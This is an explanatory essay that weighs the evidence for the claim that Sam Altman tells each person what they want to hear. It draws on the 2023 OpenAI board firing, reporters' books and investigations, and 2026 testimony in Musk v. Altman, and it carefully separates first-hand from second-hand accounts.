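# The claim that Sam Altman tells each person what they want to hear

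## What exactly is the claim, and who has made it?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others. Several people who have worked with him, including former directors and executives, say he tells each person what they want to hear, even when the messages conflict or are untrue. Altman attributes part of this to a dislike of confrontation and disputes much of the rest.

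The complaint matters more at OpenAI than it would at most companies because of how its founders set it up. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT and had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. The directors answered not to shareholders but to a mission, which was that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) should benefit all of humanity. A majority of them could remove the chief executive without warning. To use that power sensibly, they needed to know what was happening at the company, and much of what they knew came from Altman.

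On Friday 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. They were Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the three directors who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned within hours. By Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman a new laboratory to run, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed it too and apologised publicly. By Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who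 kept a seat.

In a statement reproduced in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), the directors gave one reason for removing Altman. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in its duties. In an internal memo that leaked the next day, management told staff that there had been no "malfeasance", only a "breakdown in communications". Semafor reported that a week after Altman's return, the board had still given no other public explanation, and that some employees found the lack of detail unnerving.

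"Not consistently candid" is much narrower than the claim. It concerns only his communication with the board. A chief executive can fail to be candid by keeping quiet, without saying anything false, and the phrase doesn't address whether he was trying to please anyone.

### Three charges in one sentence

"He tells people what they want to hear" sounds like a single accusation. It runs together at least three, and they need different evidence.

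The first version of the claim, the conflict charge, is that Altman gives two people incompatible messages. Examples would be promising the same post to two executives, or praising an employee to one director and criticizing the same employee to another. Proving this requires comparing the two messages and their dates, because a manager who changes his mind between conversations also leaves two people with different stories.

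The falsehood charge is that Altman says things he knows to be false. It could be true even if he had spoken to only one person. It is hard to prove because an outsider can seldom show what Altman knew when he spoke without a document that Altman had written or read.

The claim can also include a charge about motive, that Altman chooses his words to please or steer the listener. Most people would judge a man who says yes to get out of an argument differently from one who says yes to win a vote, even if both use the same words.

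Proving one of these charges does not prove the others. A careless or forgetful person can make two incompatible promises and mean both at the time. A deliberate lie can be unwelcome to the listener. And someone who tells a nervous investor only the good news, all of it true, is managing the investor without lying or contradicting himself. So when one colleague calls Altman a liar and another says he agrees with everyone, they may be describing different faults, although accounts of Altman often present both statements as evidence of the same one.

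### Loopt and Y Combinator

The oldest complaints come from Loopt, a location-sharing network that Altman started as a Stanford undergraduate and that was sold in 2012. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Loopt's managers had twice asked their board to fire him for what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She spoke under her own name, but she had not worked at Loopt, so her account is second-hand. *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, also says senior employees went to the board twice. Publishers Weekly's *The Optimist*, a review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, gives another reason he was nearly removed: allegations that he had helped former colleagues reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Those allegations have nothing to do with telling people what they want to hear. The words Toner relayed come closest to the falsehood charge,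 though "chaotic" may only mean bad management.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Loopt, made Altman its president in 2014. He left in 2019, and whether he was fired is disputed. Toner said on the same podcast that he was. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, replied on X that this was untrue. Graham said that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that when OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he meant to work full-time on OpenAI. Graham said that Altman agreed, and that they would have been just as happy if he had chosen to stay.

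The New Yorker returned to the episode in 2026. According to the unsigned summary, partners at Y Combinator had complained of divided loyalties, and Graham had privately told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". The remark as it appears in the summary is several steps removed from the conversation in which Graham is supposed to have made it. Graham disputes the magazine's account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thinks Graham's denial misdescribes what the magazine wrote and doesn't contradict it.

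Graham is the best-placed named witness to Altman's departure from Y Combinator, and his public account deserves more weight than Toner's because she was not there. But whether Y Combinator fired Altman is a separate question from whether he misled his partners. Y Combinator could have asked him to choose between two jobs whether or not he had been honest with them over the years.

### What OpenAI's staff heard in November 2023

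The claim took roughly its present form in the days after Altman was fired. When employees pressed for reasons, they were given two, according to anonymous sources cited by Business Insider. Altman had supposedly assigned the same project to two people, and had supposedly given two board members different opinions of the same employee.

Staff were understandably unimpressed. Both examples fall under the conflict charge, and neither shows much beyond it. Companies sometimes put two people on one project, either by mistake or to see who does better. A person's opinion of an employee can change, and what they say about the employee also depends on what they were asked. The second example would support the claim only if we knew that each director heard the opinion they already held, and the reported explanation did not include that.

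It also didn't include the phrase "what they want to hear." Toner, a former director, went further when she spoke publicly the following May, making the falsehood charge against Altman. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that he "started lying to other board members" in an attempt to push her off the board.

### The two books

By December 2024 commentators were using the familiar wording. *Silicon Valley's False Prophet*, a hostile essay in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, credits Altman with an "instinctual ability to tell them exactly what they want to hear", where "them" means people who "don't really build things". This is a critic's reading of Altman's public career, not testimony from a colleague.

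Two books by reporters followed in May 2025. Karen Hao, who had spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 for a magazine profile that the company disliked, published *Empire of AI*. Fortune (2025) describes it as based on interviews with about 90 current and former employees who took part in the events or knew of them. In a Democracy Now! interview, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao said that Altman "is really good at saying to people what they need to hear", and will say different things to different people if he thinks they need it. Her use of "need" instead of the usual "want" shifts the alleged motive from pleasing people towards steering them. PrometheusRoot's review of her book uses the more familiar wording, describing Altman as mirroring back "what his audience wants to hear".

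Her best illustration comes from her own interviews. OpenAI's staff had split between people who expected advanced AI to bring utopia, whom she calls boomers, and people who feared it would destroy humanity, whom she calls doomers. When she asked each group whether Altman was one of them, both said yes. Their answers are first-hand evidence of what the two camps believed, but weaker evidence of what Altman told them. People who like their boss tend to assume he agrees with them, and a man who thinks AI could go wonderfully or terribly might honestly say things that reassure both camps.

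Much of the detail in Hao's reporting comes from people she does not name. An extract from her Atlantic article, posted on Slashdot, attributes its account of Sutskever's fears about Altman to "sources familiar with his thinking". This wording protects the sources, but readers cannot tell whether they heard Sutskever express these fears or heard about them from someone else.

Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published *The Optimist* in the same week. PrometheusRoot's *The Optimist* puts her total at more than 250 interviews, and Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, says her chapter on the firing drew on dozens of conversations with insiders. Her explanation focuses more on the boardroom than on Altman's character. "There was a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board," she said on a podcast. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, which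 the site labels as AI-created and human-edited, adds in paraphrase that directors felt misled in specific instances. They could have felt misled because Altman told them falsehoods or because they had asked the wrong questions. The power struggle also gives each side a motive to describe the other unkindly.

A month later two watchdog groups published a compilation called *The OpenAI Files*. Fortune (2025) noted that much of it had already appeared in the press. The claim is now repeated so widely that it can look better corroborated than it is, and a fair amount of the repetition traces back to the same few people.

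### The New Yorker report

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a roughly 16,000-word New Yorker investigation into whether Altman can be trusted. They spoke to more than a hundred people close to him, and to Altman more than a dozen times. Farrow says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that sources were "really, really leery" of being quoted at the start but much more open by the end.

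In their radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the reporters Farrow and Marantz make the claim in their own words. They agree that Altman looks you in the eye, then Farrow begins "reflects back" and Marantz finishes "what you want to hear". Farrow adds that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". The two are summarizing after hearing a great many accounts, and Farrow says a majority of their sources found they could not rely on what Altman told them.

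Some of those sources described both the motive and the falsehood. An unnamed board member, whom Mowshowitz quotes from the article, said Altman combined "a strong desire to please people, to be liked in any given interaction" with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" about the consequences of deceiving them. Sue Yoon, a former director who let the magazine use her name, took a milder view. Farrow told The Verge that she thinks Altman can believe his own shifting sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness". If Yoon is right, the conflict charge is stronger but the falsehood charge is weaker, because Altman believes each version when he gives it and so contradicts himself without knowingly lying. Farrow leans toward her view and thinks Altman "often believes what he is saying in the moment". Hao is less sure. When Scientific American asked her, in *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire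 of AI*, whether Altman had lied about OpenAI's abilities or fallen for his own marketing, she said it was "really hard to figure out" whether he believed the grand predictions about AI or merely found them useful.

Some of the report's more solid material comes from notes kept by Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who left in 2020 and now runs its rival Anthropic. While OpenAI was closing its deal with Microsoft, he found a clause that let Microsoft block mergers, which undercut a safety commitment Altman had agreed to protect. Amodei says Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this. Months later, according to the notes, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it, and a person briefed on the exchange says Altman then denied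 having made the accusation. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

Amodei is a named, first-hand source who took notes. He is now a competitor, though he was not one when these events happened. The merger clause fits the claim rather well, because Altman's denial would have reassured Amodei if he had not had the contract in front of him. The coup story does not fit, because nobody wants to hear that they are accused of a coup. If Altman said this and then denied saying it, that looks more like ordinary office conflict handled badly.

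In a recent public example, OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to certain models on the same day that it announced a deal with Amazon to sell a new product. Microsoft executives, speaking anonymously to Farrow and Marantz, said the product cannot work without those models. OpenAI says it can build the product within both agreements. Whether the two commitments contradict each other depends on a technical question that the announcements do not settle.

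The reporters say they found no smoking gun. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the internal memos about Altman as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". An argument from accumulation can be good, but it depends on the items being independent of each other and all being instances of the same thing.

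### Musk v. Altman

Sworn statements about Altman exist mainly because Elon Musk sued him in 2024. Musk had helped found OpenAI and had given it tens of millions of dollars before leaving its board in 2018. He alleged that Altman, Brockman and the company had taken his money on the promise of a nonprofit and then turned OpenAI into a for-profit business. Altman's honesty came up because the case concerned what he had promised Musk and whether he had meant it, and because Musk's side wanted the jury to disbelieve his testimony.

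In April 2025 twelve named former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear them. In their filing, they called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. Sutskever confirmed in a deposition, which is testimony under oath before trial, that he had written a long memo for the independent directors alleging a "consistent pattern" of lying. Murati also gave a deposition. Feedbagel's *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI* lists it among its headlines. The former employees and Sutskever both accused Altman of lying, in much blunter language than "what they want to hear".

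An oath makes lying riskier, but a witness who swears to what a colleague told her still knows it only second-hand.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late. That verdict depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the harm he alleged, so the jurors could reach it without deciding whether Altman had been honest with Musk, the board or anyone else.

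## What did Murati and Sutskever tell the board?

On 6 May 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said under oath that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also accused him of "creating chaos" and of deceiving her and others at times.

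A lawyer asked Murati whether, by the fall of 2023, she had perceived that Altman was not candid, truthful or honest with her. She replied, "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. The lawyer chose the wording of these questions, and "not always" doesn't specify how often she thought Altman had misled her.

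Murati also limited her complaint, saying that her criticism "is completely management related" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She said she had a hard job in a complicated organization and wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

A document dated 30 September 2022 supports that description. It lists Murati's complaints about Altman's management, and she apparently gave it to Altman himself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes it at length. Murati objected to "constant panic", to priorities that kept changing, and to learning of Altman's worries from other people. She also wrote that she often heard "two things simultaneously" from him that seemed to conflict: that some person or project was failing, and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong.

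That sounds more like a muddled boss than a two-faced one, since he said both things to the same person. But Murati wrote the list more than a year before the 2023 firing, so it wasn't a story she put together afterwards. In it, she also asked Altman to come to her directly when he was worried and to hold detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's advice

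Her main example concerns a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of the model behind ChatGPT, and someone had to decide whether the DSB needed to review it.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She said there was "misalignment" between the two men and that the things they were telling her "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

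Keach Hagey had published a version of this in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In her account, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #12*, the head lawyer said he had never given the advice Altman attributed to him. That is a little stronger than "misalignment". Mowshowitz, who thinks the board was right to fire Altman, says skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision, but he finds misreporting the lawyer's opinion unacceptable.

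Murati witnessed both conversations first-hand, which makes this one of the best-sourced episodes against Altman, but she did not hear whatever Kwon had said to Altman. If Kwon had remarked loosely that small updates didn't need a full review, Altman might have misunderstood him or heard what he wanted to hear. If Kwon had said nothing like that, it is hard to find an innocent explanation. Altman's statement was also very easy to check, which fits carelessness at least as well as deliberate deception.

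The episode bears mainly on the charge that Altman said false things. He was telling one colleague what another had supposedly said, rather than making different promises to two people. It is also not obvious that Murati wanted to hear it. The advice would have saved her some work, but she distrusted it enough to ask about it.

### The 52-page memo

Ilya Sutskever included the same episode in the memo he sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023. Helen Toner testified that a starting point for the firing was when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

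In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the independent directors asked him for the memo after they had discussed Altman with him. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, who had asked something like whether Sutskever had screenshots. The directors already knew his opinion and wanted material to support it.

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticizing Greg Brockman and sent it to the board.

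The secrecy may have been prudent if Sutskever was right about Altman. It also meant Altman had no chance to answer the memo before the directors acted on it.

Sutskever had reached his conclusion well before he wrote anything. He said in the deposition that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) instead reports that he testified at trial to spending the year collecting evidence. On either account, Sutskever wrote the memo to argue for firing Altman and chose its examples for that purpose.

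### The episodes Sutskever lived through

The memo's example involving Jakub Pachocki, another senior OpenAI researcher, fits the claim best. Sutskever testified that "Sam was telling me and Jakub conflicting things" about how the company would be run. In Hagey's more specific account, Altman promised each man that he could set the direction of research, the company lost months of productivity, and Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. This may be the basis for the explanation staff heard in November 2023, that Altman had given two people the same project.

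If Hagey has it right, two ambitious scientists each heard that he would get the job he wanted. Sutskever is a first-hand witness only to what Altman told him, not to what Altman told Pachocki. The memo calls the episode lying, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it that way, his own lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued about relevance, and the questioning moved on without an answer. The conflict charge therefore has decent support here, but the falsehood charge has much less, since Altman might have meant each promise when he made it, or put it so vaguely that both men could take it as a yes.

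Another example dates from before Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020. According to the memo, Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman took no firm position. The memo lists this as "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other".

Sutskever's explanation under oath was milder than the heading. He said he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He did not know exactly what the conditions were, but his sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright.

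That description contains no lies or conflicting statements. A manager who avoids conflict can leave everyone hoping he'll agree to what they want, and they may well end up fighting each other, so the description doesn't show that Altman wanted the fight. Sutskever was also involved in the dispute, and his side would have lost if Altman had agreed.

### The episodes that came from Murati

Under the same heading, the memo gave "Daniela versus Mira" as an example of Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati. When a lawyer asked Sutskever who had told him this, he said, "Mira." Murati could know first-hand how Altman had treated her, but the directors heard the accusation from only one side of the quarrel.

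The memo also had a section on what it called "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. In Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Murati had complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-on-one meetings with Murati, until she told him she would not share her feedback with the board. If this account is right, Altman did nearly the opposite of telling Murati what she wanted to hear, and his conduct was a serious matter for a board that depended on executives for information.

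Murati was in those meetings, and according to the memo, Diane Yoon was too. Yoon could have confirmed or corrected the story, but Sutskever never spoke to her.

The weakest passage concerns Y Combinator. Sutskever wrote that the investor had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including creating chaos and setting people against each other. He heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The story had passed through at least three people by the time the directors read it. Paul Graham, who was involved in Altman's departure from Y Combinator, publicly denies that Altman was fired. The passage adds almost nothing to the existing dispute about that departure.

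### How much did Sutskever know himself?

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, including, he thought, one of texts between Brockman and Altman. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. As far as he knew, neither he nor any other director had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom the memo named as a witness. The memo also suggested that the directors talk to other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had.

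Why hadn't he checked? "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

Sutskever was largely passing on Murati's material, so his 52 pages of examples are weaker evidence than the testimony of many people would be, and the similarity between the two executives' complaints does little to confirm either. On GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, the memo does not corroborate Murati's testimony because she is the source of both. Sutskever's own experience adds independent support mainly in the Pachocki episode and in the dispute over Amodei's conditions, though the latter may not count for much.

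The memo's screenshots are better evidence than gossip because they preserve what people actually wrote. Murati could choose which messages to pass on and leave out the ones around them, but their wording did not depend on her memory. A screenshot of Altman's own words is good evidence of what he said, but a colleague's complaint about him is good evidence only that the colleague complained.

OpenAI's lawyer pressed Sutskever hardest on GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time, but realized in hindsight that he had known it only second-hand. He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge could still be useful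 as "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever conceded that he had been too sure, but not that he had been wrong, so the exchange was not a retraction. It was also about only one episode, so his "no" was not a defense of all 52 pages, even though no new fact had changed his mind.

At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever sounded firmer. He confirmed the memo's charge of lying and, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, said the lying was costing OpenAI trust and productivity. He said he had supported the firing because an "environment where executives don’t have the correct information" does not help anyone reach a grand goal, as quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He blamed the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and taking poor legal advice.

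So Sutskever still thought the complaint was a good reason to remove Altman. But his confidence doesn't make the memo better sourced, because he was relying on what Murati told him rather than on what he had seen himself.

### Why they changed sides

Murati and Sutskever had both signed the employees' letter within three days of the firing, and Murati's was the first signature. Field counts 78 text messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours that weekend. Murati told Altman in these messages that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this".

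Toner testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind". In Toner's account, Murati had no interest in telling her staff that her conversations with directors had been a significant factor in the firing.

Murati explained in court that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event.

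An executive could think that Altman misled people and also that firing him on a Friday afternoon would wreck the company. The 2022 list proposed remedies, so it seems to have been written by someone who wanted Altman to change. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", which suggests she was more involved than a bystander.

Murati's earlier public statements are harder to reconcile with all this. In March 2024 the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that she had gone to directors the previous October. She reportedly told them that Altman would say what people wanted to hear to charm them into supporting his decisions, and would undermine their credibility if they resisted. The article reported the same claim, including Altman's alleged motive, months before Hao's and Hagey's books came out.

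Murati denied complaining to the board, as Fortune (2024) noted. In a message to her team, she said that she had never reached out to the board about Altman. She wrote that individual directors had come to her for feedback, and that she had told them only what Altman already knew. She added that she had fought the board's actions "aggressively".

Murati's denial is mostly about who approached whom, and it leaves open whether she said what the newspaper reported. It also fits awkwardly with the screenshots she passed to Sutskever, who was himself a director. Her message could be accurate and still omit that she passed them on, which was the most important thing she did. Perhaps she thought of him as a colleague and did not know where the screenshots would end up, although he testified that he had likely shown her the finished memo, without definitely remembering that he had.

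Sutskever's reversal was more public. On 20 November 2023 he said he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). At the trial he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and added, "I felt like I put my life into it." In his deposition he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

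Sutskever was also "very unhappy" about a merger the remaining directors discussed that weekend, in which Anthropic, run by the Amodeis, would take over OpenAI's leadership. But neither he nor Murati said they switched because the complaints about Altman had turned out to be false. Their signatures are good evidence that they feared a collapse, but don't help much in judging Altman's honesty.

### What each stood to gain

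Both witnesses now run competitors to OpenAI. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* quotes him as saying he had "a big new vision". A rival may benefit when customers, investors and recruits hear that Altman cannot be trusted.

Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI makes his testimony somewhat more believable, because it left him little financial reason to tell a jury that the company's chief executive created an environment in which executives lacked correct information. When he gave his deposition he still had that interest, which had grown in value since he left, and his lawyer instructed him not to say how large it was. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. At the trial he put the stake at about $7 billion. Musk's lawyers asked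 the judge to let them treat him as a hostile witness because of it. She refused, but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

Murati and Sutskever were not neutral in 2023 either. Sutskever was competing with Pachocki over who would direct research, and Murati believed that Altman was undercutting her authority. These ordinary workplace grievances could have affected how each interpreted an ambiguous remark. Their later rivalry with Altman cannot explain the 2022 list or the 2023 memo, because both still worked for him when they wrote those documents.

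## What did the directors see for themselves, and what did the later inquiry find?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not work for Altman, so neither was competing for a job he could give. They also saw much less of him than Murati and Sutskever did. McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. The two directors can speak first-hand mostly about what Altman told the board and what he left out.

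### The safety approvals

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB, the joint safety board with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said more broadly that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner (2024) asked for comment on that interview for *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

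This accusation should be easier to check than most, because the DSB's own records would show what it had approved. It also fits the claim fairly well, since directors who worried about safety would have been glad to hear that all three features had passed. Murati describes something very similar with GPT-4 Turbo, where Altman allegedly reported a legal clearance that the lawyer had not given. Altman may have misunderstood the DSB's decision, or said without thinking that all three features were approved when only one was. But two convenient mistakes reported by different witnesses are harder to put down to carelessness than one.

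### What McCauley supposedly thought of Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that made the rival lab Anthropic's approach to safety look better than OpenAI's. According to Hetzner, Altman was furious. Sutskever said in his deposition that publishing it had struck him as a strange thing for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

According to the courtroom notes of Field and Lopatto (2026), Altman then told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director denied saying so. The director was apparently McCauley, since TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony on the subject.

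This comes closest to the claim of anything the two women describe. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. If he already leaned that way, he would have been pleased to hear that McCauley agreed. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made up only half of the six-person board, so a fourth director's support would have mattered a great deal. If Altman invented McCauley's support, he was probably trying to win a vote rather than to please Sutskever.

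McCauley knows what she said about Toner, but only Sutskever and Altman know what Altman told Sutskever. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about that discussion, he did not remember the specifics. Altman might also have exaggerated a real criticism that McCauley made of the paper. In March 2024 Altman told reporters that he could have handled a situation with a former director, probably Toner, "with more grace and care". He apologized for his manner but did not admit to misquoting anyone.

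The accusation resembles two others. Murati says Altman misreported Jason Kwon's legal advice, and Dario Amodei's notes describe Altman attributing a coup accusation to an executive who denied making it. In all three cases, Altman allegedly misrepresented what an absent person had said. That charge is more specific than telling people what they want to hear, and it fits these incidents better.

### What Altman did not tell the board

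The other incidents involve information Altman did not share. According to Hagey's account, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it, and Altman did not tell the board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that the model posed no huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents". Microsoft ran the test, so how bad Altman's omission was depends on when he learned of the test.

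OpenAI also launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had no interest in helping the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she is the mother of some of Musk's children and his lawyers represented her at the trial. But she had sent Altman a warm message after the 2023 firing, and her account matches what Toner had said publicly two years earlier.

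The last omission was that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund for investing in other companies. Directors were surprised to learn of his ownership, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in the fund's profits. Altman testified that he never received any money from it. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he explained that he served as general partner temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving the position to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences.

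That is a reasonable answer to a suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why the directors had to find out for themselves. Zilis raised a related worry about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Altman says he recuses himself from such deals and leaves them to the boards of the companies involved.

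These three omissions support the board's published complaint that Altman was "not consistently candid", but none of them shows him fitting a message to a listener. Keeping awkward news from directors could be described as telling them what they want to hear, but the phrase would then apply to many other chief executives too.

McCauley told the court that the directors were there to oversee the for-profit business and did not trust the information they were getting, TechCrunch reported. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, said that failing to give a board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts and did not vouch for them himself.

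### "A pattern of behavior"

Toner told the jury in her recorded deposition that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. The directors spoke among themselves of a "pattern of behavior". Ortutay and O'Brien quote Toner as saying that it related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

McCauley's deposition, which the jury watched on 7 May 2026, was harsher. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behavior, according to Bay City News (2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

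Headlines picked up the phrase "toxic culture of lying" from McCauley's testimony, as in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). McCauley said that people in the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. But she did not work there, and by the Bay City News account she was describing what the board was hearing about the culture. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of her own loss of trust, but only second-hand evidence of how the staff behaved. Some of what the board heard came from Murati and Sutskever, so her testimony is not fully independent of theirs. When Musk's lawyer put the phrase to Altman, Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony (Harrison Dupré, *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*).

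In 2024 Toner explained why the board took so long to act. She said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors could no longer believe him. But a busy executive whose omissions were innocent would always have an explanation ready, just as a practiced liar would. The pattern is damning only if a fair number of the explanations were false, and the directors never properly tested whether they were.

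### How the board went about it

Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side before acting. The board also had not pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever, who voted with her, attributed the rush to inexperience "in board matters".

Altman testified that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why. He warned them that announcing his firing in a blog post would cause chaos. The directors told his executives little more. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

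The directors may have had a decent motive for their silence, since a full explanation would have revealed that Murati, whom they had just put in charge, had supplied the screenshots. But it was a disastrous choice, because they were accusing Altman of withholding information while refusing to tell 770 employees why their boss was gone. Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission.

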